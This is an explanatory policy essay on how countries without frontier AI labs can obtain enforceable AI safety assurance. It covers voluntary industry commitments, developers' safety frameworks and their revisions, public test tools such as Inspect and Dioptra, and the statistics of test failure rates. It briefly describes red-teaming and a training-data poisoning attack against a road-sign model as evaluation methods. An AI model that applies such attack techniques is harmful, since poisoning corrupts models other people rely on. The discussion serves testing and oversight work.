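# Public AI safety testing and enforceable assurance in countries without frontier labs

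## The steps between a principle and an enforceable check

In public AI safety testing, governments or bodies acting for the public examine AI models to find out what the models can do and whether their safeguards hold. The results matter most when they contribute to assurance, which is evidence that a system meets a stated requirement, checked by someone with standing to do so. Assurance is enforceable when a law or contract requires it and sets a consequence for missing evidence or a failed check. A government that hosts the companies building the most capable models can demand such evidence from people on its own territory before a model goes on sale anywhere, but most governments host no such company.

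These companies, usually known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms use to build their products. There is no agreed definition of the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it by performance and includes any system that trails the state of the art by no more than a year on a broad suite of tests. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, instead sets a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) adopts the Californian threshold. A model trained with relatively little computation can therefore perform near the frontier yet fall well short of that threshold.

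Few countries have a frontier lab because few have the means. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on a hand-picked list of notable models from the research group Epoch AI. For 2025, the list has 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a looser class than "frontier", so a country can appear on the list without having a frontier lab. Companies working alone produced 87 of the year's 95 models, and universities working alone produced one. The computation behind a leading model has grown by several orders of magnitude, and the equipment is concentrated in a few places. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

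France, Canada and the United Kingdom are borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues put both companies below the Californian threshold, based on outside estimates of computing effort as of July 2026. A government can license, tax and question a domestic developer of this kind, but that developer does not make the strongest models the country's citizens use. The United Kingdom is hard to classify because Google DeepMind works in London but belongs to an American company. Stanford HAI files DeepMind's research under Google.

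### Meeting a model after its training

A country without a frontier lab mainly loses the chance to act early. A developer determines a model's capabilities while training it, and every product built on the model inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and if it can, the material can appear wherever people can use the model. Inspecting any single product will not reveal such a capability, because one model serves many purposes.

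A model reaches Nairobi or Santiago inside a product that a local firm sells, through a contract that a ministry signs, or as a service that residents use directly from a foreign website. At that point, the government can instruct only the seller, the buyer, the platform and the firms it already supervises. It "cannot license or tax" the developer, as Schwab and colleagues put it. A market as large as the European Union can still set conditions for foreign developers that want to sell there, but smaller countries have less bargaining power.

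People disagree about how much this matters. Anton Leicht, a critic of attempts by such states to regulate frontier developers, concludes that they should work on how people deploy models. Much useful regulation works this way. A bank supervisor, for example, can stop a bank from using a chatbot no matter who developed it. But a supervisor who regulates only use still needs facts about the model, and the developer holds most of them. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too.

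A country without frontier labs cannot simply wait for others to do the testing. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) points out that markets may supply too little safety because a company bears the cost of safety measures while everybody benefits. Governments are similarly tempted to rely on one another's efforts. Test results from elsewhere also may not apply locally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates a test's technical rigour from its contextual validity, meaning whether it fits the place where people will use the system. A Kenyan health ministry may learn very little about medical advice in Kiswahili from a rigorous English-language test designed for American users.

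### Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation

Engineers and regulators developed a vocabulary for checks long before AI, and the inspection of passenger lifts illustrates it. The European Union's law on lifts, *Directive 2014/33/EU* (European Parliament and Council, 2014), sets out a procedure for final inspection. The installer applies to one "notified body" of its choice and submits documents that include the plan of the complete lift. The European Commission describes a notified body as an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess certain products before they go on the market. The body's inspectors examine the lift against the health and safety requirements annexed to the law. If the lift passes, the body puts its identification number next to the CE mark and issues a certificate that lists the examinations and tests, but it may also refuse to issue one.

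Loading the car and measuring whether the brakes hold is a test. The standard reference for these terms is *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. It defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. In an audit, the auditor gathers information, which may include test results, drawings and maintenance records, and judges how far the object fulfils requirements set beforehand. Certification is a statement by an independent body that the object fulfils those requirements. Accreditation is a statement that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, describes its role as checking certifiers.

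It also matters who does the checking. Under the ISO/IEC standard, a check by the supplier is a first-party check, even if an outside consultant does it under the supplier's control. A check by a buyer or by someone who represents users is a second-party check. The standard's examples include government purchasing offices and product regulators. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user interest in the product. Only a third party can certify; a supplier's statement about its own product is a declaration. A developer's safety report on its own model is therefore a declaration, however thorough, and so is a report from a contractor whom the developer directs. According to the standard, a statement of conformity does not by itself carry any legal guarantee, so any guarantee has to come from a law or a contract.

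Writers on AI use the same words less consistently. Adan and colleagues use "evaluation" for the empirical assessment of models and systems, including standard sets of test questions and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Brundage and colleagues also apply the word to assessments of companies, and reserve "frontier AI audit" for outside examinations with deep access to non-public information. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for an examination of the technology alone and "assurance" for an examination of both the technology and the process behind it, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. It is least confusing to use "evaluation" for empirical tests of what a model does, can do or refuses to do, "audit" for the wider comparison with fixed requirements, and "assurance" for the checked evidence that results.

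Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

### The seven steps

Governments have endorsed principles like "AI should be safe and trustworthy" at a series of summits, but such principles don't specify who must comply or what to measure. A country needs seven things to turn one into a check that someone must pass.

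1. A requirement with a threshold. Nobody can test whether a model is "safe". A tester can find out whether it refuses at least 99 of 100 requests for help with bank fraud, to take an invented figure.
2. A party who must meet the requirement. This may be the developer, the firm that sells a product or the ministry that uses it. If the duty falls on a user who cannot alter the model, about the only remedy left is to stop using it.
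3. Access to the system. Testers often have black-box access: they can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, without seeing its internals. Adan and colleagues note that this is too little for many rigorous audits. Open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, ease the problem, though a download does not include the developer's internal records.
4. A valid test. It has to measure what the requirement is about, in the language and setting where people will use the system, and on the version they will use. Developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.
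5. A judge independent of the developer. Companies want to release products, which puts pressure on their own safety teams to narrow the scope of a check or sign off early. For Adan and colleagues, independence also means freedom from undue influence by whoever supplies the evaluator's computers and funding. The evaluator must be able to repeat the tests and to keep going over time.
6. Disclosure to an authority. Developers that let outsiders in can substantially influence what the outsiders examine and publish, and when. A bad result has to reach a body with the power to act, in full, even if the public sees a redacted version.
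7. A consequence. This can be a refused certificate, a fine, a cancelled contract or an order to withdraw the product.

A country can build these steps in almost any order and share some of them with other countries, but strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. For example, the Glória funicular, a hillside railway in Lisbon, derailed on 3 September 2025 after its cable broke, and 16 people died. The operator, Carris, had to meet requirements for the cable. According to the BBC's *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings*, accident investigators found that Carris had acquired an unsuitable cable in 2022, that nobody had tested it before installation and that Carris's engineers had exercised no oversight.

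An inspection on the morning of the crash found the cable in order, the German broadcaster DW (2025) reported. But the inspection was visual, and nobody could see the point where the cable broke without dismantling its attachment, according to Portugal Resident's *Not fit to take passengers*. The inspectors had neither access to the critical part nor a test that could have found the fault. The records were also unreliable, since investigators found that a maintenance entry did not match the work done (The Portugal News, 2025). No authority was ready to receive a bad result or act on one. The national transport regulator had no powers over the historic line, Trenvista reported, and it was unclear which public body did.

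The cause of the accident has not been established. Executive Digest's *Acidente/Elevador* (2026) reports that investigators could not determine in their preliminary report whether the unsuitable cable contributed to the break, which came after 337 days of use, and that they have postponed their final report to the end of March 2027. Assurance failed whether or not the cable contributed, because anyone who asked on the morning of the crash, 3 September 2025, would have been told that the maintenance plan was up to date, even though the cable was unsuitable. In November 2026, more than a year later, RTP's *Elevador da Glória. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos* (2026) reported that outside auditors had confirmed non-conforming cables on Lisbon's historic lifts.

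Governments have tried to supply the middle steps for AI (access, a valid test and an independent judge) by founding AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI. The British one is called the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ten such bodies form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Kenya is its only African member. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But the British institute depends on developers agreeing to take part, and it cannot order them to fix problems. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed have created an evaluation body, but only the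 European Union's AI Office has the power to act on what an evaluation finds.

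## What voluntary commitments promise and what they have delivered

Much of what governments have obtained from frontier labs since 2023, like the British institute's testing, depends on the developers' agreement. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company or state can break without legal penalty. These promises vary a good deal in what they require and in whether an outsider could detect a breach.

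### Bletchley and Seoul

The first AI summit was held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. In its summary as chair, the UK government announced that a number of countries and developers had agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models" before release. The UK government's record of the session, *Safety Testing* (2023), is worded more cautiously. In it, ten countries and the European Union "recognise their increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models, each for models developed within its own borders.

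The text gives a country without a frontier lab only one thing, which is that governments plan to share test results with other countries where people will use the model, if they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Such a country could hardly tell whether the others had kept their word. If no results arrive, there may have been no test, or the testing government may have judged the results too sensitive to send.

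Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models for testing before release, but they were slow to do so. In late April 2024, nearly six months later, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Developers did later let the British and American institutes test their models, but testing by the American government is still largely voluntary. In August 2026 it finalised a set of tests of models' ability to hack, which labs may decline to take (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

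Sixteen companies made a more exacting promise in Seoul in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the main American labs, Mistral, Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The text (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024) required each company to publish a safety framework, which is its policy for handling severe risks from its models, by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework has to set thresholds beyond which the company would regard a risk as intolerable, and describe what the company will do if a model reaches one. The signatories undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold.

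Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether the company has followed it, because the company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Signatories may also withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. They should still share it with "trusted actors", including their home governments, defined as the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. For nearly every frontier lab, that is the United States or China. Labs are free to brief other governments, such as those of Kenya or Chile, but none has promised to.

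### Hiroshima and New Delhi

Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which started in February 2025, companies fill in a questionnaire about their own practices in seven areas, such as risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the full answers on a public website. The answers are the companies' own declarations, but outsiders can see who has not filed. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine developers. Of these, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed a report, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries.

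By the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, governments had largely stopped talking about safety. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in the Seoul declaration, 6 in the Paris declaration and none in the New Delhi declaration. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the official New Delhi text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Its passage on security creates no obligation that a participant could breach. In it, the participants recognise "the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks "that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They also recognise the development of the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing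 tools.

The declaration has wider support than any earlier summit text. The count of endorsers rose in the weeks after the summit, and DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) still gave 89 in early March. The ministry lists 92: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. They include China and Russia, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, neither of which joined the Paris statement. Countries can agree more easily on a text that asks for so little. DFRLab criticises the lack of enforceable safety standards but concedes that the earlier summits were not set up to produce binding ones either.

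Thirteen developers separately signed the Frontier AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Indian developers such as Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. The signatories promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, which should help governments study the effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to strengthen the testing of models in underrepresented languages and cultural settings.

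The undertaking on languages could matter a great deal to countries that import their models, because a Kenyan health ministry, for example, can learn little from an English-language test. It is also very easy to keep. As Singh and colleagues describe the undertaking, a developer arguably strengthens its testing by adding one test in one language, and it keeps its promise even if the model does badly. A missing usage report would be easier to spot, but such a report provides little evidence of whether a model is safe.

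### Compliance with the White House promises

The most detailed compliance study covers an earlier set of promises, the eight commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple joined the following year. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on about three quarters of them. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For instance, it is unclear how much a company must do to count as "advancing privacy".

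The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did well where they had other reasons to act. For example, all sixteen described what their models can do, which also helps them market those models. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-made content was 92%, but half the companies make no audio or image models and so had no such content to mark.

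The companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model, and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which is impossible with eleven zeros and a top score of 67%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the American institute.

These scores could be too low or too high. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, but the companies had never promised to publish most of what the researchers were looking for. Some companies also have good reasons not to publish details of their security. But Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms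 prevents anyone from detecting exploitation there.

The study also does not show whether the promises changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that the early signatories were already doing more of what the commitments describe. The study does establish that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises, so outsiders had to reconstruct each company's compliance from blog posts and technical reports.

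### What became of the Seoul frameworks

At Seoul the companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, so that part of their commitments is easy to check. The list of signatories later grew to twenty. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute still found none from Mistral or from Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai. But the deadline probably had some effect on the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025.

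The frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development.

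Those percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. The companies never promised to meet aviation industry standards, and Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents contain, which may differ from what the companies do. More importantly here, they argue that the commitments are worded so vaguely that it is difficult to tell whether a company has kept them.

The signatories had also promised to explain publicly any changes in their approach, with reasons. To see whether they did, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the frameworks and checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision. The study covers 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven developers. xAI published no account of its four revisions. In the other eight, developers left 64% of material changes unidentified, if identifying a change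 means letting readers learn what kind of commitment changed and in which direction. The figure is 30% if a bare mention of the topic is enough.

Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Developers were less open about these changes than about improvements. On the strict reading, they failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments and 52% of those that strengthened them. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, "e.g. 2x" the pace of 2020 to 2024. It removed the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling outside research and government access. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's list of twelve changes did not mention this.

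These figures should be treated with caution because language models did much of the coding and no second person coded the texts independently, though other models that repeated part of the work found the same pattern. The three-quarters figure also leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If we include them, weakenings make up a little under half of all changes. Because companies added some promises while loosening others, it is harder to say whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

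In July 2026, seven experts reviewing for the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators and gave none of them better than a C+. The grades cover much more than whether companies kept their promises, including whether a company's leaders endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The table below shows these overall grades alongside the companies' records on particular promises. The White House scores come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from the Future of Life Institute.

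| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Seoul framework, mid-2026 | Hiroshima report | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | Filed | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | Filed | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Published | Filed | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | None | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Signed, none published | None (outside G7) | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | None (outside G7) | D− |
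| xAI | Did not sign | Published | None | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | None (outside G7) | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed, none published | None | F |

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The same reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's case is the best documented. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, five days after the New Delhi declaration, it published a third version without that commitment.

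Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that the policy would have required for future models. The post cites a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing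 development*.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and recast stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it calls nonbinding.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than many people had believed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They criticized the change at first but came to think it better to admit a constraint than to keep a commitment that nobody would follow in practice. They also see value in the new risk reports, though Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They worry that other companies will follow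 Anthropic in weakening their commitments but won't add similar reporting.

Anthropic explained the revision at length, but Zhu counts 86 material changes and finds that Anthropic did not identify 58 of them on the strict reading, or 27 on the lenient one. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with most of its revisions but did not publish one for this one, its largest. Whether or not Anthropic was right to change course, a government that had relied on the pledge had no say in the decision and no claim against the company afterwards.

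### How well the case for voluntary measures holds up

Supporters can point out that voluntary commitments take effect sooner than laws. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, whereas California's law on large developers took effect in January 2026. For the two and a half years in between, most places had no alternative to voluntary commitments. But companies are much slower to deliver on commitments than to sign them, as the eight missing frameworks show.

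Voluntary measures are also flexible. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment and apply the same approach in countries with very different legal systems. This is a serious advantage while testing methods are immature. A legislature that had written biological thresholds into law in 2023 might have chosen ones that nobody could measure. However, companies alone decide how to use this flexibility, and competition gives them reasons to use it badly. When one lab weakens its standards, others have an incentive to follow, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Anthropic had hoped instead for a "race to the top". This partly happened when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, but by 2026 all three companies were loosening their pledges.

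A government that cannot compel a developer to open its models may still get access by asking, as the British institute has. Companies sometimes offer more access than anyone could have required. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access on the same level as employees. But a developer will give this kind of access to evaluators it trusts or governments it needs, and few countries without a frontier lab fall into either group.

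The best-supported argument for voluntary commitments is that they lead to law. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the commitments when companies signed them at Seoul but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". California, New York and the European Union have since adopted such measures, and now expect large developers to have the kind of framework that companies first wrote voluntarily. Anthropic counts this among the successes of its policy, with some justification. But these places have frontier labs or markets that developers cannot give up. The commitments have not led to law in the same way in smaller countries that import AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports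 that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

### The steps a promise can supply

Voluntary commitments are best at naming a responsible party, which is one of the seven steps between a principle and an enforceable check. This has some value for a country whose laws may not reach the developer. A commitment can also provide access for as long as the developer chooses to grant it, and companies can help create valid tests by putting money and staff into work such as evaluations in Kiswahili.

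Voluntary commitments have a poorer record of setting a requirement and a threshold for meeting it. Companies could promise a measurable result, but most have chosen wording that leaves the decision to them, and Google DeepMind removed a number from its wording. Companies can also commit to disclosing information to an authority, although under the Seoul text the fuller version goes to the company's home government. Any other country would need a separate agreement with either the company or that government.

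A company cannot guarantee independent evaluation through a voluntary commitment. It can invite an outside evaluator, but as long as it chooses the evaluator and sets the terms, the evaluator's independence depends on the company's goodwill. If the company breaks its commitment, the only consequence is damage to its reputation.

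## Shared test software and test sets

A government can test a model itself rather than rely on the developer's account of it, and it need not write the software to do so. Several public bodies give away test frameworks, which are programs that feed tasks to a model, record the answers and score them. The best known is Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute released in 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including in the United States.

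### How Inspect runs a test

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants to know whether a chatbot recognises patients who need urgent care. Testing this with Inspect would take five steps.

1. The task set. The ministry collects messages in Kiswahili of the kind patients send, such as one from a mother whose child has had a fever for four days and will not drink. Clinicians write a target for each message, in this case that the child must see a health worker today.
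2. The set-up. Inspect's term for this part is the "solver". The simplest solver passes the message to the model unchanged, but the ministry would do better to add the standing instructions that the real product gives its model. A more elaborate solver turns the model into an agent, which can search documents or run code over many steps. Inspect can run that code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot affect the rest of the computer.
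3. The model call. Inspect sends each prompt to a commercial model over the internet, or to an open-weight model on the ministry's own machines. The ministry can rerun the whole test on a competing model by changing the model's name. It can also put every message to the model several times, because models vary their answers even at the setting that should remove randomness.
4. The scorer. For multiple-choice questions, Inspect only has to compare letters. For free text, it can pass the reply and the target to an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. Judges make mistakes, and may make more of them in some languages than in others.
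5. The log. Inspect saves the prompts, replies, scores and settings in a file that anyone can open and read. A second laboratory can rescore the same replies with a different judge without paying for the model again.

None of this is hard to program, and many research groups have written their own version. But home-made code contains errors of its own, and outsiders struggle to repeat the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends shared frameworks for both reasons and names Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples. Both come with many public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) already installed.

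### Tools from Singapore, the United States and the OECD

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a regulator, launched AI Verify in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and made the code open source in 2023. The software suits older kinds of AI, such as a model that sorts loan applicants by risk. It measures whether the model treats groups of applicants differently, which inputs drive its decisions and how well it performs on distorted data. A company also fills in a checklist on how it manages the system and can use the answers to compare its practices with foreign standards.

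Project Moonshot, which tests language models, followed in 2024. It combines benchmarks with red-teaming and has a web interface for people who don't program, so a consumer agency without engineers could at least start with it.

In 2026 the regulator and its AI Verify Foundation published version 1.0 of the Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability. The kit gives guidance on testing a finished application, including the company's own instructions, documents and filters as well as the model. It covers how to choose a measure that fits the application's purpose. For example, a firm that screens job applicants may care most about keeping every strong candidate or about rejecting every weak one, and a test designed for the first aim can miss failures at the second.

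Singapore's emphasis on applications suits countries that import their models, because the application is the part a local company can change. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises further advice from Singapore's institute on testing a whole system. The advice is for evaluators to identify the risks of the particular use, build a realistic test environment and representative data, and combine fixed rules, automated judges and human reviewers.

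The American standards agency, NIST, offers Dioptra, software that measures how much an attack degrades a machine-learning model. For example, a tester can add doctored images to the training data of a model that reads road signs, apply a defence, and compare the error rates with and without the defence. Dioptra is more useful to an agency that trains or adapts its own models than to a ministry that buys a chatbot.

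The OECD runs a Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, where developers list their tools and users add accounts of how they applied them. A ministry can use the catalogue to find tools more quickly, but it cannot learn from a listing whether a tool works in Kiswahili or whether anyone will still maintain it next year.

### The Trusted AI Commons

India proposed a collection specifically for the Global South. The Safe and Trusted AI working group, one of seven that prepared the New Delhi summit, took up the idea. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, an Indian technical university, led the group with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. Participants discussed an "AI Safety Commons" at a meeting IIT Madras hosted in December 2025 (IIT Madras, 2025). The agenda, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), lists datasets and benchmarks, tools, best practices and governance protocols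 as possible contents of the commons.

Shortly before the summit, the head of the government's IndiaAI Mission also proposed a common funding facility for this and a second repository of AI applications, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*. On 17 February 2026, the OECD and the summit's organisers invited developers to submit open-source tools that assess or monitor AI systems. Mozilla, Mistral AI, the British institute and ROOST joined them in the call, which closed on 31 March. The organisers promised to feature selected tools in the OECD catalogue, and the submissions were to inform the Commons.

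The summit declaration describes the Commons as a "non-binding and voluntary collaborative platform" (quoted in Basu 2026, *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*). A separate framework document, listed in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* of the summit, adds some organisational structure. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes a federated repository with a small secretariat in India, an informal steering group that meets twice a year and volunteers who contribute the material. Countries can use and adapt whichever material they choose, and nobody has to comply with anything or accept liability.

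CPPR counts 22 countries and UNICEF as endorsers of the Commons, including Brazil, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom but not the United States. Singh and Ravindran (2026), in the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, instead apply the figure of 22 countries to the working group's guidance note on AI governance. The two lists may overlap, or one source may have confused them.

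Four months after the summit, the Commons was still not open. Ravindran said in that podcast, published on 19 June 2026, that the organisers had begun to gather resources and would announce the repository soon. It seems not to have launched since. India will host the site. Ravindran also said that the project had not received enough money to develop anything itself, so for now it could only collect other people's work and make it easier to find. Contributors would then bear the cost of keeping their own tools up to date, and a tool whose author lost interest would become outdated.

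The similarly named Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of success stories, did open at the summit, with more than 80 stories from over 30 countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Governments find it easier to supply success stories than working tests, which someone has to debug and revise whenever models change.

Basu doubts that repositories of this kind achieve much. India earlier promoted one for digital public infrastructure and a portal for cybersecurity cooperation, and Basu calls the results relatively modest. Such projects let India lead without taking sides in disputes between larger powers, but listing a good practice neither pays for it nor transfers the technology behind it. CPPR is more hopeful and argues that shared benchmarks would meaningfully improve the ability of a country like Nigeria or Tanzania to check an AI system that its government wants to buy. Both can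 be right, since a ministry with no tests would benefit from a good list if somebody has built the tests on it.

Ravindran suggests that companies could help. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA all supported the idea of the Commons, and AI companies already fund MLCommons, which maintains benchmarks and is working on tests for underrepresented languages. Companies are probably the quickest source of money, but they would be helping to pay for tests of their own systems, so a government that relied on the tests would want the final say over their content.

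### What 24 failures in 400 can prove

A regulator has to decide what a score from a test framework proves. Suppose the law allows a health chatbot to miss at most 5% of urgent cases. The ministry sends the chatbot 400 urgent messages, and it misses 24 of them, or 6%, which looks like a breach.

But a different set of 400 messages would have produced a slightly different count. The standard error measures this variation and equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of messages. Here it is √(0.06 × 0.94/400), or about 1.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 3.7% to 8.3%. If the ministry repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The 5% limit lies inside this interval, so the ministry has not shown whether the chatbot meets the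 limit.

Because the interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, the ministry needs four times as many messages, 1,600, to halve it. If the failure rate stayed at 6%, the interval would then run from about 4.8% to 7.2%, which still includes 5%. Raising the lower end above 5% would take roughly 2,200 messages.

Lawmakers can decide in advance how to treat doubtful results by specifying who has the burden of proof. If the supplier must show that the true rate is below 5%, the same formula lets a chatbot pass a 400-message test with at most 13 failures. If the regulator must show that the rate is above 5%, the chatbot passes unless it has at least 31 failures. A chatbot with 24 failures would therefore be kept off the market under the first rule but allowed under the second. If the law specifies only "no more than 5%", whoever reads the test report must choose which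 rule to apply.

The formula also assumes that the messages are independent and representative of what patients write. If the ministry had written 40 messages and reworded each one ten times, it would have closer to 40 observations than to 400, and the true interval would be much wider. Giving the model the same message repeatedly also helps little, because it averages out variation in the model's responses without adding any new kind of patient.

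### What an evaluator should report

Uncertainty of this kind is one of several things that the International Network wants evaluators to report. Its guidance is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring, and it applies to them only if they choose to follow it. A ministry could, however, write most of its recommendations into a contract with a testing firm. They come to roughly this:

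- Why the evaluator ran the test, exactly what it measures and what it leaves out.
- Which version of the model the evaluator tested, and which company was running it.
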